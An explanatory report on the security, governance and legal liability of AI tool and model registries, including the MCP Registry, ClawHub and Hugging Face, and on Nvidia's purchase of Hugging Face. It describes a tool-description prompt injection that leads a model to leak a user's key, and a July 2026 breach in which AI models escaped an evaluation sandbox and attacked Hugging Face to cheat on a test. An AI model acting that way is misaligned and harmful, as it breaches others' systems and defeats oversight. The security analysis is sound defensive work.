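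Anyone can report a server by opening an issue on GitHub. A maintainer needs an administrator account with the project's own email address to edit an entry, according to Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations*. To remove an entry, the maintainer marks it as deleted, which hides it from normal searches but leaves it available to anyone who asks for deleted entries. Maintainers erase an entry completely only in extreme cases, for instance if its text is itself unlawful. The project has also developed a way for publishers to change the status of their own entries.

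When the MCP Registry removes an entry, a marketplace's users are not protected until the marketplace copies the removal. In the discussion before the launch, a developer from NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, worried that a subregistry that was slow to update could keep a harmful server available after the official registry had deleted it. One of the MCP Registry's developers replied that package registries were responsible for deleting malicious code, but acknowledged that the MCP Registry probably also needed a central way to deal with bad entries. Package registries can't help when an entry points straight to a web address, because they have no package to delete.

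A publisher who disagrees with a removal can open a GitHub issue that names the server and explains why it did not break the policy. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and offers no appeal to anyone outside the project. The Core Maintainers can overrule the working group, but the policy does not mention appealing to them.

### Changes after listing

In August 2026 Kraishan collected the whole registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, package or web address. Kraishan classed 40.6% as having changed silently, keeping the same identifiers while their meaning or destination changed. These included 370 that had moved to a different host under the same name.

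The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds because Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, and 36.4% of the servers had one. Many publishers were probably improving a one-line summary. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, which looks more like correcting mistakes than deceiving users.

The 370 moves matter more, even though Kraishan thinks most were routine. An attacker who took over a publisher's account could make the same change, and the registry cannot distinguish a malicious move from a routine one. The protocol also doesn't warn people who have already installed the server.

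Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the registry from late April to late July 2026 and found it more stable than Kraishan did. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's percentages exclude servers with a single version and cover up to eleven months. Kraishan's 51.1% falls to about 21% when every server in the registry is counted.

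Bharti's figures also allow a rough estimate of the work needed to keep up. About 39 descriptions changed each day in the last month of the study, and about 175 new servers arrived each day over the whole period. At five minutes each, one person would need a little over three hours a day for the changes and nearly 15 hours for the new servers. A company could manage that, but not a working group whose leads need to commit only two or three hours a week. Watching only the servers that change most would not solve the problem, because Bharti found that rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the established servers whose descriptions later changed.

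Neither study could measure changes to the tools. When an AI application connects to a server, the server sends it a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. The language model uses this list to decide what to do. The registry's format has no place for the list, so none of the 72,606 version records contains one. A calendar server could add a tool that deletes appointments without any change to its registry entry. Publishers can't edit the entry for a published version, so the web address in it stays the same, but what the server at that address does can still change.

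A new tool description can do harm. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes a tool supposedly for adding two numbers, whose description tells the model to first read the user's private login key and pass it along as an extra input. When Li and Gao tried this kind of attack in Cursor, a programming application, two of the three language models misused Cursor's built-in tools in all five attempts. Newer models may resist better, but a user who checked the registry would still see no sign that the description had changed.

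Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and flagged a serious weakness in 11.1% of them. Many of these were false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 correct, a pooled precision of 0.56. Precision was 0.93 for findings that a server accepts any version of the software it depends on. It was only 0.17 for findings of code that might let an attacker run commands, because that risk depends on what the program later does with the text it receives.

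After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a serious weakness. Most of these were open to the network without proper access controls. The scanner found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions, though it could have missed disguised ones. The scanner's errors don't affect the figures for changed entries, which come from comparing each version's record with the next.

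Kraishan recommends that the registry store the tool list for each version, and that applications ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to a new host. Application developers can add the consent request without waiting for the registry, since an application can remember the host it first connected to and warn the user if that host changes.

### Whether subregistries do the checking

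The registry's maintainers can't make subregistries check anything. Anyone may copy the registry's entries. A marketplace that does so must not imply that the official registry endorses it, but it has no duty to scan the entries. The same server can therefore appear in one marketplace that has examined it and another that has not.

The best evidence on how marketplaces behave comes from Li and Gao, who collected 67,057 entries from six catalogues in the summer of 2025: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, PulseMCP, Smithery and npm. The official MCP Registry had not yet opened, so the results show how carefully these catalogues checked their own listings but not how they treat entries from the registry.

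Four of the six registries mostly link to code hosted elsewhere. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in these four, and in 212 cases a stranger could have registered the abandoned GitHub account and put new code at the old address. Another 304 entries had a similar weakness because their owners had changed account names. On mcp.so, some publishers had pasted their own GitHub tokens into public setup examples. Five of the tokens still worked, and an attacker could have used them to alter the publishers' servers. mcp.so did not reply to the researchers, but the working tokens were gone when they checked again.

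At mcp.so, 6.75% of links were dead and 209 entries were open to takeover, compared with 0.14% and two at PulseMCP. A marketplace can evidently keep its links working if it makes the effort. But Kraishan cites a study by Guo and colleagues, who found that more than half of the projects on six marketplaces were invalid or of little value. The official registry also has dead links. Kraishan could not find the GitHub repositories listed for 2,548 of its servers.

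GitHub announced its own subregistry eight days after the official registry launched. According to Vaquill, GitHub said it would list servers from the official registry automatically and sort them by stars and activity. That helps people find popular servers, but Kraishan found almost no correlation between stars and security weaknesses. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes a setting that gives employers more protection by restricting staff to servers in a registry the company chooses. The company still has to decide which servers to include.

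Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, does more before it lists a server. It builds many of the servers in its catalogue itself and signs them, so users can tell whether someone has altered them. The container also limits which of the user's files a server can reach, but it can't stop the server from giving the language model misleading instructions.

Smithery lists servers and also runs them for their publishers. In 2025 researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that a publisher could make Smithery's build system read files outside the publisher's project. Those files included a credential that gave control of thousands of hosted servers. Smithery fixed the flaw after GitGuardian reported it. A subregistry that hosts servers can inspect them more closely and switch off a bad one, but a single mistake can expose all its publishers. The official registry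 doesn't run the servers it lists, so it could not have failed in this way.

A company can also lose interest in its catalogue. Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* record that Google ended the catalogue's support for MCP servers on 30 July 2026, less than eight months after opening it as a preview. Customers could still connect directly to the servers of supported Google services.

Some subregistries do part of the work, but users cannot easily find out which part. The maintainers could help without scanning code themselves. They could invite subregistries to report which version of a server they examined, when and with what method, and show these reports beside each entry. They could also publish a running list of removals, as the NuGet developer suggested before the launch, so subregistries would not have to search the whole catalogue for deleted entries. Users could then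 avoid subregistries that reported no checks or were slow to act on removals.

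## When the law holds a registry operator liable

The MCP Registry's maintainers expect other organisations to check the servers they list, but a court might not accept that if a listed tool harmed somebody. In one hypothetical case, Anna installs a calendar skill from a public registry, and the skill steals her bank login and empties her account. In another, someone downloads a LoRA of Beth's face from a model hub and uses it to make sexual pictures of her. Neither woman can find the person who uploaded the file, so each asks the operator to pay her and to take the file down.

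Operators often rely on a hosting exemption, a legal rule that shields a host from liability for users' content if the host meets certain conditions. An operator that breaks those conditions loses this defence, but to hold it liable, Anna or Beth must still show that it broke some other law, such as a duty to take reasonable care.

Anna should try her bank first. Banks in the EU, the UK and the US generally have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, with exceptions such as late reporting. Her bank might argue that she authorised the payment by letting an agent act for her. Nobody has a similar duty to replace cryptocurrency stolen from a wallet she controls herself, and such wallets were one of ClawHavoc's main targets.

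### The EU's hosting exemption

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers services offered to people in the EU, even if the operator is elsewhere. Article 6 protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content, or that removes it quickly after finding out. To defeat a claim for damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

Suppose Anna's skill was omnicogg, which JFrog described publicly in March but people could still download from ClawHub in mid-May. She could argue that OpenClaw must have known by April, but she would need evidence that somebody there had read JFrog's report. A formal notice is better evidence. Every hosting service must have a system for receiving notices, according to EdLaw's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services*. Under Article 16, a notice counts as knowledge if a careful operator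 could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A notice about password-stealing malware should pass that test, but one about Beth's LoRA might not, unless the LoRA's name or sample pictures showed what it was for.

It is less clear whether a scanner's warning counts as knowledge. Article 7 lets a host look for illegal content without losing its protection, and Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor. But Hugging Face let people download the model that Hala Ali found in May 2026 even though it had itself marked the model as unsafe. A judge could reasonably decide that the company was aware of the danger. Such a ruling would give Hugging Face a reason to block flagged files or to stop showing warnings.

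Under Article 17, a host must usually give the publisher specific reasons when it removes, hides or demotes an entry. Online platforms, which are hosts that also show users' content to the public, must let publishers appeal free of charge for at least six months. People whose notices the platform rejected can also appeal, so Beth could challenge a refusal. Either side can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decision isn't binding. Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content.

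Small operators are exempt from some of these duties. The Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises* defines them as firms with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. They don't have to publish yearly moderation reports or run the appeals system, but they must still handle notices and give reasons. Hugging Face is too large to qualify. The OpenClaw Foundation probably qualifies, so a publisher whose skill it removed might be entitled to reasons but not to an appeal.

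A volunteer-run registry might argue that the act doesn't apply to it, because the act covers services normally provided for payment. If the argument succeeded, the registry would escape the act's duties but also lose the exemption from liability. The European Commission has interpreted the act's scope broadly. In 2023 it designated Wikipedia, which runs on donations, as a very large online platform.

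Beth may have a better claim under data protection law. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held an online marketplace responsible for the personal data in a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court said the marketplace should have checked before publication that the advertiser was the woman herself or had her consent, and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid this duty. The marketplace's terms let it reuse advertisements for its own purposes, so the ruling might not apply to a hub with narrower terms. But if it does cover hubs, one that published a sexual LoRA under Beth's name could owe her compensation even if nobody had complained about the file.

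### Security duties and open-source stewards

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for manufacturers of digital products. Their reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). When attackers exploit a weakness in a product, its manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

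A registry that only hosts other people's software mostly avoids these duties. Under the act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. An operator would be a distributor only if it supplied the software as part of a business. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 also confirms that non-commercial open-source software is generally outside the act, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*.

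The act also created the role of open-source steward. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes stewards as organisations that support open-source projects without directly selling them. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) lists hosting source code as one form of support, but the definition requires sustained support for particular products that businesses use. The Python Software Foundation would therefore probably be a steward for Python itself but not for every package that strangers upload to PyPI.

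Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. They must adopt a documented security policy and encourage developers to report weaknesses, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). They must also report some serious incidents affecting their own systems, but regulators cannot fine them under the act. These rules do not give Anna or Beth a direct claim for money.

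### When software counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Article 4 counts software as a product.

Anna would still struggle to use it. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Software doesn't qualify just because it is free, since companies also give software away for commercial reasons, but a hobbyist's skill probably would. The skill might not even count as software. Lexaris reproduces a recital under which information, including "the mere source code of software", is not a product. A skill written entirely in English looks more like information than software. Working scripts would make it look more like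 software.

The type of loss is also an obstacle to her claim. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. It does not list stolen money, and the directive's recitals exclude purely financial losses. She could claim if the skill had wiped her family photographs, but perhaps not for the money stolen from her account.

Beth's claim fits the directive better, although she never used the model. Article 6 covers medically recognised psychological harm, and Article 13 prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability on the ground that somebody else's act contributed to the damage. She would have difficulty showing that the model was defective, since it did exactly what its user wanted. A court would consider foreseeable uses and the safety that people in general are entitled to expect. It would also presume a defect if the model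 broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.

Even then, the victim's claim would be against the manufacturer. Under Article 8(4), an online platform is liable for the product only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and makes the product look like its own or supplied under its control. It can still avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. Hugging Face and ClawHub would rarely meet the conditions for liability, because they show the publisher's name beside each entry and many publishers are hobbyists rather than traders.

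An operator is more likely to be liable if it does more than host. A company that puts its own name on a product, or substantially modifies it and then supplies it commercially, can count as its manufacturer. Docker builds and signs many of the MCP servers in its catalogue, so it is more likely to be liable than the MCP Registry, even though its checks make those servers safer. Article 15 stops a liable operator from excluding its liability by contract, so Hugging Face, if liable, could not defend itself by pointing to its statement that users are responsible for checking files.

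### The EU's ban on tools for making sexual images

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deals with Beth's problem more directly. It amended Article 5 of the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*.

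Providers may not release a system intended for either purpose, or a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The seven image editors that undressed a person in AI Forensics' test did so after a plain request, so their providers would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Users break the ban only if they intend to make such material, and the AI Act doesn't cover private, non-professional use. Criminal law would apply instead to someone who made Beth's pictures at home.

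Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts many open-source systems from the Act's rules, but not those that fall under Article 5. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued before the amendments passed that open-source providers who took suitable precautions should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. The final text goes some way towards this. Under recital 12, what a provider must do after people get round a system's safeguards depends partly on how the provider released it, including whether it was released as open source.

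Other open-source exceptions concern paperwork. Under Article 25(4), as amended, people who publish open-source tools or components don't have to sign an agreement with each maker of a high-risk system that uses them. This exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. Developers of those models have less to document if they release them openly, unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

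The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it and releases it under their own name, so Hugging Face is not usually the provider of the models it hosts. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes Commission guidelines under which uploading a general-purpose model to a public hub can count as placing it on the market, which puts the duty on the uploader. The ban applies to AI systems. A Space where users upload photographs of people and get back undressed versions is fairly clearly a system. A LoRA by itself is only part of one, so Beth's LoRA might fall outside the ban until somebody builds it into an app.

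The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* similarly argues that bans on apps don't cover the underlying models. But the ban can reach Hugging Face indirectly through the Digital Services Act. If a provider may not lawfully offer a Space, Hugging Face knows it is hosting something illegal once it receives a well-substantiated notice about that Space, and it must then remove the Space or lose its exemption from liability.

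### Section 230 and the Amazon cases

American law protects operators more strongly against claims for damages. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Anna's complaint that a registry should have removed a skill is a complaint about publishing, so a court would probably dismiss it. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied this protection even when the operator had received a warning.

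Victims can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over something the operator did itself. The anonymous-messaging app Yolo had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others. In 2024 a federal appeals court let victims sue for misrepresentation because Yolo apparently had not done so. OpenClaw said in June 2026 that every skill would go through its checks before publication, though its documentation promised less. A user who relied on the June statement might have a similar claim if OpenClaw published a skill without those checks.

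An operator may also be liable for how it ranks listings. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a video of a choking challenge. An appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. In 2025, a different appeals court reached the opposite result on Facebook's ranking system. Hugging Face ranked the fake Privacy Filter first on its trending list, so it could face a claim under the TikTok ruling, though probably not under the Facebook one.

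Courts have also disagreed about whether Amazon is the seller of goods that other businesses list on its site. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded. Amazon had stored the battery, taken payment for it and shipped it. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim depended on Amazon's part in the sale, not on the content of the listing. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court allowed such a claim over a hoverboard that another business had listed and shipped directly. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control, the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not the seller because it had never owned the product.

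A registry that lets people download files for free looks much less like a shop. One that sold skills, handled the payments and took a commission would be closer to Amazon, especially in California. Even then, Anna would have trouble recovering her loss under strict product liability, which in the US generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses. Courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI, but that case concerned the company's own app, not a file someone else had uploaded.

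Section 230 would probably protect a hub that only hosted the LoRA of Beth. It is less likely to protect Hugging Face if a Space made the pictures on the company's own servers, since a court might decide that Hugging Face had helped create them. California's AB 621 lets victims sue businesses that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. A hub that kept hosting such a service after proper notice would be an obvious defendant, though it would surely argue that Section 230 overrides the state law.

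### American removal laws

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives Beth a much faster remedy for the pictures. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The rule also covers realistic AI-made images. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it and can act against nonprofits as well as companies, but Beth cannot sue a platform under the rule herself.

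The law applies to public services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, such as messages, images and videos. Civitai's picture galleries seem to fit. Hugging Face could argue that it mainly hosts models and code, though the law's list of content types isn't exhaustive. Even if the law covers both hubs, it only requires them to remove an "intimate visual depiction", and a file of weights isn't one. Beth could get a sample picture removed from the LoRA's page within two days, but the LoRA itself could stay available.

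Copyright law might apply to the LoRA. Under Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host keeps its protection against copyright claims only if it removes infringing material promptly after a proper notice. Beth probably owns the copyright in any selfies used to train the LoRA, but if a professional photographer took the pictures, the photographer probably owns the copyright and Beth needs their help.

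She would also have to show that the LoRA contains copies of her pictures. In November 2025, two European courts disagreed about whether models contain such copies. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures used to train it. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A small LoRA trained on twenty selfies may memorise more of each picture than a general model does, so Beth might have the stronger argument.

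### British law

The UK kept the hosting exemption it had adopted as an EU member, so a British court would also ask what the operator knew. The country's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers goods and electricity but probably not a downloaded file, so Anna could not count on it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the act in 2025. She could sue for negligence, but English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the victim.

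Beth could report whoever made the pictures to the police. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

The British government has also targeted the tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. The offence covers tools "made or adapted" for this purpose, so it would not cover a general image editor just because somebody misused it. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban tools for undressing adults in images, and The Next Web reported in 2026 that it planned to do so by the end of that year.

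These offences matter to hubs because the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry users' content to take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine services that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act defines content to include "data of any description", so a model file can itself be illegal content if possessing or supplying it is a crime. A hub must then remove the file as well as any illegal pictures.

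| Law | Time limit for removal | Whether it reaches a model file |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 6 and 16 | "Expeditiously" | Yes, if offering the model is illegal |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, section 3 | 48 hours | No, only pictures and videos |
| US DMCA, section 512 | "Expeditiously" | Only if the file contains a protected work |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 10 | "Swiftly" | Yes, if possessing or supplying the model is a crime |

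### Lawsuits and investigations so far

No lawsuit reported in 2025 or 2026 appears to have sought to hold Hugging Face liable for a user's model, though suits against smaller registries may have gone unreported. The best-known case involving Hugging Face is a suit against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at the company in July 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the claim without merit.

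Regulators have come closer to holding a registry operator liable. In July 2026 the European Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings about Hugging Face and pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). This is an early step, well short of a formal finding or a fine. Australia's regulator, eSafety, has had the clearest effect so far, since Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns.

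Operators may still be liable despite the lack of lawsuits. Someone who loses a few hundred dollars to a malicious skill has little reason to fund a test case against a foreign company, and may never learn which skill caused the loss. The EU's new product rules and its ban on undressing tools are also too recent for courts to have applied them.

### The argument over stricter liability

The case for stricter liability is that operators can prevent some harm cheaply but have little financial reason to, because without liability they would pay for the review while users bear the losses from theft. Suppose the law made ClawHub pay $10,000 for every malicious skill it left online. In June 2026 its own system classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, so leaving them all up would cost about $2.06 million. Paying someone $60 an hour to read every skill for five minutes would cost about $337,000,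 so the review would pay for itself if it caught a sixth of the malicious skills.

The same arithmetic can lead an operator to delete harmless work. Let B be what an entry is worth to the operator, p the chance that it leads to a claim, and L the cost of a claim. The operator gains from keeping the entry only if

B > p × L

A free skill may be worth a few cents to ClawHub. If L is $10,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of a claim has an expected cost of a dollar, so ClawHub would do better to delete the skill, even though the people who use it would lose all its benefits. ClawHub would probably start with the 38% of skills that ClawScan flagged as suspicious.

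Reviewing a skill can reduce p, but reviewing model weights reduces it much less because weights are hard to judge. Broad liability would therefore encourage ClawHub to read more skills, but might simply encourage Hugging Face to drop amateur models.

In 2018, Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for services that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the vote because it did not want to risk its other services, even though most people who placed those ads had nothing to do with trafficking.

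Stricter liability would also favour rich operators. Microsoft can pay lawyers, reviewers and insurers for npm much more easily than the Python Software Foundation can for PyPI. A new registry would have no safety record to show an insurer, so it would probably pay more for cover. Civitai blocked British users in July 2025 because it found the Online Safety Act too costly to comply with, and a nonprofit registry could make the same decision. Exempting small operators would help them survive, but attackers could then move to the registries with the fewest checks.

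The Next Web describes another objection from defenders of open source, that a rule against hosting tools that people misuse would also condemn GitHub and every cloud company. This is a good argument against holding Hugging Face liable for what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers, but it is much weaker when a Space generates the pictures on Hugging Face's servers.

A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. An operator would be liable if it ignored a specific, well-supported notice for more than a few days, broke a promise about its checks, or kept running a harmful tool on its own machines after a warning. It would not be liable for malware it had no reason to know about, as long as it had basic protections such as upload limits and a quarantine. Under that rule, OpenClaw might owe something to people who installed omnicogg weeks after a proper warning, but not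 to the first person to install it. To discourage false notices, the rule should require anyone who knowingly sends one to compensate the publisher, as the DMCA already does in copyright cases.

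## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and the risk of one dominant hub

The liability rules apply to whoever runs a registry, and Hugging Face may soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and also publishes its own models. If the sale closes, Nvidia would own the best-known model hub while competing with many of the companies that rely on it.

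### The agreement and the reviews

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, according to DW. Nvidia, Google and Salesforce were among the investors in a 2023 funding round that valued it at $4.5 billion. In 2025 Hugging Face turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia, in an offer that valued it at $7 billion, according to Outlook Business. Fortune (2026) reports that the founders wanted to stay independent, and the money would have made Nvidia their largest minority shareholder. Nvidia will now pay roughly $11.9 billion to Hugging Face's investors and set aside up to $1 billion in shares to keep its staff, according to PYMNTS. The price is nearly double the valuation in the offer Hugging Face rejected about a year earlier.

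In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Huang promised that the hub would stay open to every model developer, keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and not require users to have Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to a securities filing cited by Fortune (2026).

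The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report of 28 October that relied on two unnamed people. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report. *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions.

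The US Justice Department was already investigating Nvidia's other deals and its treatment of customers. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese article by 鲍, says officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment. It adds that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) expected significant concern from EU regulators, but no formal EU review seems to have opened by early December. Whether EU merger rules apply to a deal automatically depends mainly on revenue, and Hugging Face probably earns too little in Europe for them to apply. A member state might have to refer the deal to the European Commission, as Italy did in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run efficiently. The Commission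 approved that purchase without conditions.

British and Chinese regulators can also review acquisitions of small companies. France is investigating Nvidia on antitrust grounds, but the case concerns its conduct, not this purchase.

### How an owner could disadvantage rivals without removing anything

Suppose an engineer at a bank searches Hugging Face for an open model that can read contracts, and the bank is willing to run it on chips from AMD, one of Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia could change the search ranking so that its own Nemotron models, or models it has tuned for its chips, appear higher, without removing any others. The trending list has even more influence than search because, as Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* notes, it reaches people who weren't looking for a particular model.

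The engineer then opens a model's page to find out how to run it. The sample code could assume Nvidia chips, and the deploy button could preselect a cloud service that uses them. The version for AMD chips might take two more clicks to reach and come out a month later. Hugging Face also sells hosting, so it could offer a discount on Nvidia's hardware or charge rival clouds more to appear in its menus.

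Hugging Face's records could show that the bank had downloaded three contract-reading models in a week. Nvidia's sales staff could then call the bank before AMD knew the bank was looking for chips. The research firm Gartner told product leaders in *NVIDIA's Hugging Face Acquisition Bets on Open Weights* (2026) to plan for their download data to become Nvidia's asset. Shah, an analyst quoted by Webull, thinks usage data could also help Nvidia design its software and future systems.

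Small nudges add up. Imagine 100 customers who would have chosen AMD, and suppose that ranking, defaults, fees and sales calls each divert 10% of those who remain. AMD keeps

100 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 66

customers and loses about a third of them, though no single step looks very serious. Each step also has an innocent explanation. Most users probably do have Nvidia chips, for example, so sample code for those chips suits most users. Apple gave similar explanations when its own apps came first in App Store searches.

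Nvidia has reasons not to favour its own chips. Fortune (2026) explains that people who download open models need hardware to run them, usually Nvidia's. Nvidia therefore gains when more people use open models of any kind, especially as OpenAI, Google and others design their own chips. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, argued that weights are just numbers, which open programs such as vLLM can run on many companies' chips. That makes it hard for Nvidia to lock anyone in completely.

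SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) argues that Nvidia paid for trust and reach, and would lose both as soon as the platform favored Nvidia's products. That is probably right about obvious favoritism, such as a ban on AMD's software, but less convincing about a slight bias that outsiders can't distinguish from a normal change in the rankings.

The risk of losing income from the hub is also a weak deterrent. Hugging Face takes in an estimated $150 million a year, so losing a fifth of it would cost Nvidia $30 million. A rack of Nvidia's most advanced chips costs several million dollars, so the profit on about a dozen extra racks might cover the loss. Morningstar's *Nvidia* describes the deal as immaterial to Nvidia's financial results.

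### The July 2026 breach

Even an impartial owner has to keep intruders out. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI later said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation. The models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test (Stan, *American models broke into Hugging Face*, 2026).

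The models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used, and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. On 16 July it was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data, and it advised all users to replace their access tokens.

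The intruders apparently wanted to pass a test. Criminals with the same access could have tried to reach the systems that store public models. If they had succeeded, they could have replaced a popular model's files with a version that stole passwords when it loaded. Anyone who downloaded the latest version would have received it under the original developer's name. The intruders at Hugging Face had a weekend, while the malicious LiteLLM releases were online for only about two and a half hours.

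A change to the weights themselves might have lasted longer. An attacker could make a programming model write insecure code in rare situations, and no scanner can reliably find such a change. Hugging Face could find altered files by comparing their fingerprints with earlier records, but only if the intruder hadn't changed those records too. A developer who specified an exact version of a model and checked it against a fingerprint stored elsewhere would have been much safer than one who downloaded the newest files.

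As at npm, the attackers could have kept a publisher's stolen token for months after Hugging Face had shut them out, then uploaded new versions under that publisher's name. Companies also keep private models and data on the hub, and nobody can reverse the theft of those.

Hugging Face closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been weaker. Nvidia could pay for more of this work. But if Nvidia connected the hub to its own systems, an intruder in one company's systems might reach the other's.

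A hub can also fail without an attacker. In October 2018 GitHub lost the connection between two of its sites for 43 seconds, and its databases got so far out of sync that repairs disrupted the service for just over 24 hours. If Hugging Face had a similar failure, people who had already downloaded their models could keep working, but a company whose cloud servers download the weights each time they start could not add servers until the hub came back. The company can avoid this by keeping its own copy of each model, which for most companies costs little compared with the computers that run it.

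### One government's orders, users everywhere

Chinese-developed models made up 41% of Hugging Face's downloads over the year to August 2026, the largest share of any country. Stan reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave CNBC this figure. Hugging Face itself used a Chinese model to analyse the intruders' activity after the breach. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours.

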